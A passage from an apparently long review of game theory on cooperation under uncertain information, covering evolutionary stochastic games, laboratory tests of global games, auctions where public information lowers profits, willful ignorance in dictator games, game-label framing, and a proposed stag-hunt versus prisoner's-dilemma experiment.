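| Defector's payoffs until the rich state and cooperation return | 1.8, 0 | 1.8, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1.8, 0, 0.3 |
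| Total | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Total from cooperating for as many rounds | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The second game differs only in that the players stay in the poor state until at least one of them cooperates there. Staying in the poor state is now part of the punishment for defection. After a defection, players who use win-stay, lose-shift both defect for one round in the poor state, and they must then cooperate there before the rich state returns. Defecting therefore no longer benefits a player, even if the players do not know which state they are in.

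Both kinds of population cooperated often in this second game, but the uninformed populations cooperated more. Information reduced cooperation by making more strategies possible. Some of the informed players' strategies differ from win-stay, lose-shift only in rare situations, so they earn almost the same payoff and can spread by chance. Once they are common, defectors can sometimes invade.

The harm can be larger when the environment recovers slowly. In one case, any defection leads to the poor state, and mutual cooperation there restores the rich state with probability 0.2 per round. Uninformed populations used win-stay, lose-shift almost all the time. Among informed players, a more "ambitious" version that refuses to continue mutual cooperation in the poor state did better against win-stay, lose-shift. Its spread made the population vulnerable to constant defectors.

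Kleshnina and colleagues then counted how often each effect occurs. If the players' actions fully determine the next state, there are 64 possible games. When earnings have almost no influence on whom players imitate, information makes no difference in 32 of the games, increases cooperation in 16 and reduces it in 16. When earnings matter more, information makes no difference in 21 games and increases cooperation in a clear majority of the rest. Only two of the 64 games showed a sizeable benefit of ignorance for any of the payoffs examined. In a search of 46,656 games with random changes of state, information also usually helped, and any benefit of ignorance was often small. No simple rule predicted which games were exceptions.

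These counts do not contradict the result from the two-state game, in which openly informing one player destroyed cooperation. Kleshnina and colleagues compare populations in which everybody knows the state with populations in which nobody does, and leave imperfect signals and the case of a single informed player as possible extensions. Unusually, their uninformed players also cannot, or do not, infer the state from their payoffs, even though a player whose partner has just cooperated receives either 1.8 or 1.3, depending on the state.

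In most later work on changing environments, the players can see the state but are uncertain about something else. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, use both timeout rules and a harsher rule under which only mutual cooperation restores the rich state. Their Bayesian player starts by treating all of the opponent's possible strategies as equally likely, updates after each round, and copies the one that seems most likely. Many fixed strategies cannot displace this Bayesian strategy, particularly those that are more selfish in the rich state. It also increases cooperation and keeps the population in the rich state more often, provided that ordinary tit-for-tat is not among its competitors.

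In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents learn by trial and error in an environment that is in its rich state only if both players cooperated in the previous round. They observe only the current state, but it tells them whether both players just cooperated. Agents who cooperate in the rich state and defect in the poor one are therefore in effect using grim trigger without remembering any actions. If the rich state's benefit is b, the cost of cooperating is c and the next round counts δ times as much as the present one, a player who defects gains c now and loses b − c in every later round, so cooperation holds as long as δb is at least c.

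## What experiments show

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying people, usually students, according to how they and others choose. The experiments closest to the models give players noisy signals. In theory, players in a global game use cutoffs, which approach the risk-dominant point as signals become very precise.

### Do people use cutoffs?

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups in which everyone knew the state with groups in which each member had a private signal of it. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona with 345 students playing in groups of 15.

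Each student chose between A, which paid a fixed 20, and B, which paid Y if enough of the 15 people in the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90. In most sessions, B needed ten supporters when Y was 40 and five when it was 60. Choosing B was a mistake if Y was below 20, and a single supporter was enough if Y was above 76. Between 20 and 76, the game was a stag hunt. In another stage of each session, A paid 50. Everyone saw Y in 13 of the sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private number within 10 of it.

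Students did use cutoffs. About 92 per cent of first-time participants' plans fitted a cutoff and included no choice that was sure to be wrong. In a typical group of 15, 11 students behaved this way in the first round and at least 13 did in the last four rounds. The table compares the predictions with the value of Y at which B began to succeed.

| | A pays 20 | A pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Y at which everyone gains if all choose B | 20 | 50 |
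| Predicted cutoff with private signals | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed with private signals | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Observed when everyone saw Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |

With private signals, the theory's prediction is close when A pays 20 but 11 too high when A pays 50. A cruder rule, that students act as if each of the others were tossing a coin, does better in the second case, where it predicts a switch to B at 56. This gives some support to Morris and Shin's defence of the theory, that people can reach its predictions through a simple guess about others, although the guess and the theory give different predictions in a group of 15.

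Public knowledge of Y allows several equilibria, so some economists feared that it would make behaviour erratic. Heinemann and colleagues found no sign of this. When everyone saw Y, a single value separated all of B's failures from all of its successes in 24 of 26 stages, compared with 9 of 24 with private signals. Some of that difference is expected, because errors in the private signals would blur the line even if everyone used the same cutoff. Public information also lowered the threshold for B's success by about 2.5, and students earned more.

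### Do more precise signals make people more cautious?

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, varied how precise the signals were. In the experiment, 202 students at New York University played in pairs for 50 rounds. The value of θ averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 50. The safe action paid 0. The risky action paid θ − 18 if it succeeded and lost 18 if it failed. It succeeded if both players chose it and θ was above 0, or if θ was at least 100. Both players gain from taking the risk together whenever θ is above 18, but the risky action is risk-dominant only above 36.

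The theory predicts lower cutoffs when signals are vague, but the students behaved quite differently. In the theory, players with vague signals rely more on the prior, whose average θ of 50 is favorable. With precise signals, the cutoff moves towards 36 by the usual global-game argument.

| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (both see θ) | Several equilibria | 22.1 |
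| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

About 93 per cent of students with noisy signals used cutoffs, as the theory predicts. But the most precise noisy signals made students bolder, and more than three quarters of those who saw θ exactly set the cutoff at 18, the efficient level. With a signal error of 1, students earned 34.5 on average, compared with the 23.6 they could have expected at the predicted cutoff. Luck must explain part of the difference, since a planner choosing for both players from the same signals could have expected only 29.3.

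To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked 58 of the 202 students, whose choices are not in the table above, what they thought θ was and how likely the other player was to take the risk. Their estimates of θ were accurate on average, but they overestimated the chance that the other player would take the risk when signals were precise and underestimated it when signals were vague. The students seem to have treated what Awaya and Krishna call fundamental and strategic uncertainty as one thing, so that they felt surer the other player would take the risk when they felt surer of θ.

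This result is evidence against the long chains of belief in Acharya and Ramsay's model. At a signal of 30 with an error of 1, a player who takes the risk gains about 12 if the other player does too and loses 18 if not. She therefore needs to be 60 per cent sure that the other will take the risk. The theory predicts that she will play safe, but the typical student took the risk. Pairs stayed together for all 50 rounds, so familiarity could have helped, but cutoffs were similarly efficient when partners changed every round.

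The experimental results are mixed. Heinemann and colleagues report that in a two-player experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, with a few discrete states, people settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium whether their information was public or private. The risk-dominant strategy in that game was also the most cautious one, so the result cannot show whether people chose it because it was risk-dominant or because it was cautious. The results may therefore differ between experiments because of the payoffs.

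These games also provide only limited evidence about rivals. When θ is low, the risky action is a bad choice, and neither player profits if the other takes it. Each player has reason to fear that the other will not join in, but not that the other will exploit them, as could happen in a prisoner's dilemma.

Szkup and Trevino let subjects choose the precision of their own signals. A quarter of those who chose the lowest precision took the same action whatever signal they saw. Their later paper, *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (2025), compares a game with a nearly identical decision for one person. Subjects acquired too much information in both, but they gave their private information too much weight only in the game.

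### Would people choose information that hurts them?

If public information can lower everyone's payoff, people who understand this should prefer to do without it. Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, used an auction at Berkeley to test whether such information lowers payoffs and whether people prefer to avoid it. They recruited 124 people and reported auction results for 105. In each of ten rounds, two bidders competed for an object that had a private value to each of them. The higher bidder won and earned their own value minus their bid. Opponents changed every round.

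One group of bidders saw both values before bidding, and the other saw only their own. The values were usually close together, such as 65 and 63. If both bidders know these values, the one with 63 should bid up to 63 and the one with 65 should bid just above that, leaving a profit of about 2. Bidders who don't know the other's value can safely bid lower.

| Average profit per round | Both values public | Own value only |
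|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 5.91 | 8.04 |
| Round one | 8.30 | 14.93 |
| Round ten | 4.08 | 9.73 |

Public information lowered profits, but by less than the theory predicts. With Jamison and Karlan's values, bidders who followed the theory exactly would have averaged about 2.9 when both values were public.

Before the auction, all participants said which rules they preferred and how much they would pay to have them, an amount they might then be charged. According to the paper's abstract, about half preferred to have the values made public, but the results table shows 72 out of 105, or 69 per cent. Either way, many people were willing to pay for rules under which they would earn less.

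Jamison and Karlan attribute this preference for public values to ambiguity aversion. Subjects had earlier chosen between betting on an urn with a known mix of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. Those who most disliked the unknown urn were up to 40 percentage points more likely to want the values made public. People who bid in round numbers also preferred public values, which suggests that some may have wanted to avoid hard thinking. Neither explanation shows that subjects understood the trade-off and accepted the lower profit. To see the harm, a bidder has to work out how the opponent will use the information, and the subjects chose before they had tried either set of rules.

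Experience did help some people. In an earlier version that Jamison and Karlan (2005) ran with 246 students in Durban, players tried one of two sets of rules before choosing between them, and 47 per cent chose public values. Bidders who saw only their own value earned more in the first stage, but not in the second. Students who had once seen that the values were close seem to have kept bidding aggressively after they lost that information. Of those who tried both sets of rules and earned more without the information, 68 per cent came to prefer not having it.

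The bidders' interests never align in the auction. Both always want to win at a low price, and each is unsure only of the other's strength. Still, the results are discouraging for agreements not to look, such as the two governments' agreement not to test their weapon. Such agreements depend on people seeing that shared knowledge can hurt them, and most of the Berkeley bidders either did not see this or did not mind.

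### Would people rather not know whether interests conflict?

In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang published a nearly direct test of whether people want to know if their interests conflict with someone else's. The experiment uses a *dictator game*, in which one person, the dictator, decides what both receive. The dictator chooses between option A, which always pays the dictator $6, and option B, which always pays the dictator $5. A coin toss determines what each option pays the other person.

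| Dictator's choice | Dictator gets | Other gets if interests conflict | Other gets if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Some dictators knew from the start that they were in the conflict version. Others could click a button to find out for free which version they were in, or choose without looking. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with 54 students at Emory University, 27 of them dictators. They used folders and sealed envelopes so that even the experimenters didn't know who chose what. In their experiment, staying ignorant took as much effort as looking.

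| | 2007 experiment | 2009 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Chose B when told of the conflict | 74% | 78% |
| Stayed ignorant when they could look | 44% | 53% |
| Chose B in the conflict version when they could look | 37% | 22% |

None of the dictators who stayed ignorant in the conflict version chose B in either experiment. The repeat experiment is very small, and its 22 per cent is only two people out of nine, but the drop from 78 per cent is still statistically significant.

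A purely selfish dictator has no use for the information. A dictator who cares how much the other person gets should always look, because looking is free and shows which choice is generous. Only 26 per cent of the informed dictators in 2007 acted selfishly, so if the two groups were alike, at least 18 per cent of people must have avoided a fact that would have led them to give up a dollar. They seem to have minded being knowingly unkind more than they minded the other person's loss.

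Much larger samples give similar figures. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Being able to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that an average of 45 per cent stayed ignorant across 14 studies of the same basic game. The share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, so the average is a poor predictor of behaviour in any particular setting.

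Small details of the procedure explain some of this variation. Grossman and Hua report that far more people stay ignorant when ignorance is the default than when they have to choose it, and that time pressure also increases ignorance. In one experiment, putting the decision to look and the choice between A and B on separate screens reduced ignorance substantially. Some people may also be inattentive. In the 2007 experiment, 19 per cent of dictators in the aligned version, including some who had looked, chose B, which gave both people less.

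Only one person chooses in this game, so it tests whether people want to know, not whether they reach an equilibrium. A dictator who stays ignorant gains no strategic advantage, since the other person cannot respond. The dictators take the extra dollar by default and avoid learning of a reason to give it up, which is the opposite of Bear and Rand's model, where agents cooperate by default and look for a chance to defect. If a government declines to study whether a weapon threatens its neighbour, an observer would have a hard time telling if it is keeping the peace, as in the two-state game, or avoiding an uncomfortable fact.

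### How do people guess which game they are in?

Outside the laboratory, people do not get payoff tables and have to judge a situation by how it looks. In 2004 Liberman, Samuels and Ross published experiments on the effect of a game's name. American students, and Israeli pilots and their instructors, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". In the first study, 48 male Stanford undergraduates played seven rounds, according to a summary on Coconote, a note-sharing site.

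The game's name strongly affected cooperation, both in the first round and overall, and the effect was much larger than people who knew the players had expected. Those people's predictions about who would cooperate also failed to separate cooperators from defectors. Other researchers have since found the same effect. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* lists several experiments in which "Community Game" produced more cooperation than "Wall Street Game" or "stock market game". Its own results suggest that the associations players bring to a game affect cooperation much as a label does.

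Most of the evidence suggests that the label makes people expect more kindness from others, rather than making them kinder themselves. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) described the same choices as either giving or taking. The wording changed both behaviour and beliefs in two-person dilemmas, but had no significant effect in dictator games, where players have no one else's choice to predict. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) cites similar evidence that labels do not change choices in dictator games. It also describes a test in which players move one after the other, so the second player has nothing to guess.

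If this is right, a label affects play through the coordination types described in earlier sections. A friendly title gives such a player and the other person a reason to expect cooperation from each other. The label can therefore move them from one equilibrium to another, even though they already know the payoffs.

A partner's past behaviour is another clue to their type. In the theory of Kreps and his co-authors, doubt about the other player's type sustains cooperation in a long but finite prisoner's dilemma, because ordinary players gain by appearing friendly. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, removed much of that doubt by showing first movers how their partner had behaved in an earlier experiment. Cooperation rose, although the theory implied it would fall because partners could no longer build a reputation from nothing.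 A cooperative record increased trust, but a bad record did not reduce it. People may trust a known defector more often than the models predict.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests how two people choose when they don't know whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and direct tests of that situation are very rare. The closest idea is Arend's "expected game" (2020), in which the parties decide using the expected payoffs from two or more games that might be the real one. That is the averaged game, so it covers only the case in which neither player knows which game is real, while the theory's most surprising claims are about what happens when one player finds out.

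The two-state game could be run as an experiment. With 1 added to every payoff so that nobody loses money, mutual cooperation would pay 4, mutual defection 2, and cooperating with a defector 0. Defecting against a cooperator would pay 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. A computer would draw the stag hunt with probability 0.6, and partners would change every round to prevent retaliation.

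The experimenter would then vary the chance that player 2 sees the state, and tell both players what that chance is. This avoids having to deceive player 1, as a test of secret knowledge would. These are the predictions for the most cooperative equilibrium:

| Who sees the state | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Always | Always |
| Player 2, with probability 1/4 | Always | Unless he sees a prisoner's dilemma |
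| Player 2, with probability 3/4 | Never | Never |
| Player 2, for certain | Never | Never |
| Both | In the stag hunt | In the stag hunt |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. Player 1 has the same payoffs and the same knowledge of the state in both, so only her suspicion of player 2 can explain a difference.

An experimenter would face an awkward problem with the first row. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium there, and players have to be 91 per cent sure of each other to cooperate. If everyone defects in every treatment, the experiment shows nothing about information. Different payoffs cannot solve this. Let g be the gain from cooperating with a cooperator in the stag hunt, t the temptation to defect against one in the prisoner's dilemma, and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. Openly informing one player destroys cooperation only if

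pg < (1 − p)l

while cooperation is risk-dominant among ignorant players only if

pg − (1 − p)t > l

Both conditions cannot hold at once. So wherever information could do this kind of harm, the cooperation it would destroy was already fragile.

Fragile cooperation is possible in a laboratory, however. In Szkup and Trevino's treatment without noise, a player who takes the risk at θ = 20 needs to be 90 per cent sure that her partner will too, and most students had cutoffs below 20. Practice in an ordinary stag hunt, or a public recommendation to cooperate, might build similar confidence, which an experiment could test by asking players to predict each other's choices. A second experiment could use Osborne's game with a safe and a trusting action, which has a single equilibrium under each information structure. If trust collapsed there when player 2 learned the state, a switch between equilibria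 could not be the explanation.

Kindness also makes players' choices harder to interpret. A player who values a dollar for the other person at more than 25 cents of her own would rather cooperate with a cooperator even in this prisoner's dilemma, so for her both states are stag hunts. Choosing B over A in the dictator experiment when the conflict is known requires the same degree of kindness, and about three quarters of people chose B. The experimenter would therefore have to watch each person play both games with the state known before drawing any conclusion from how they play without knowing it.
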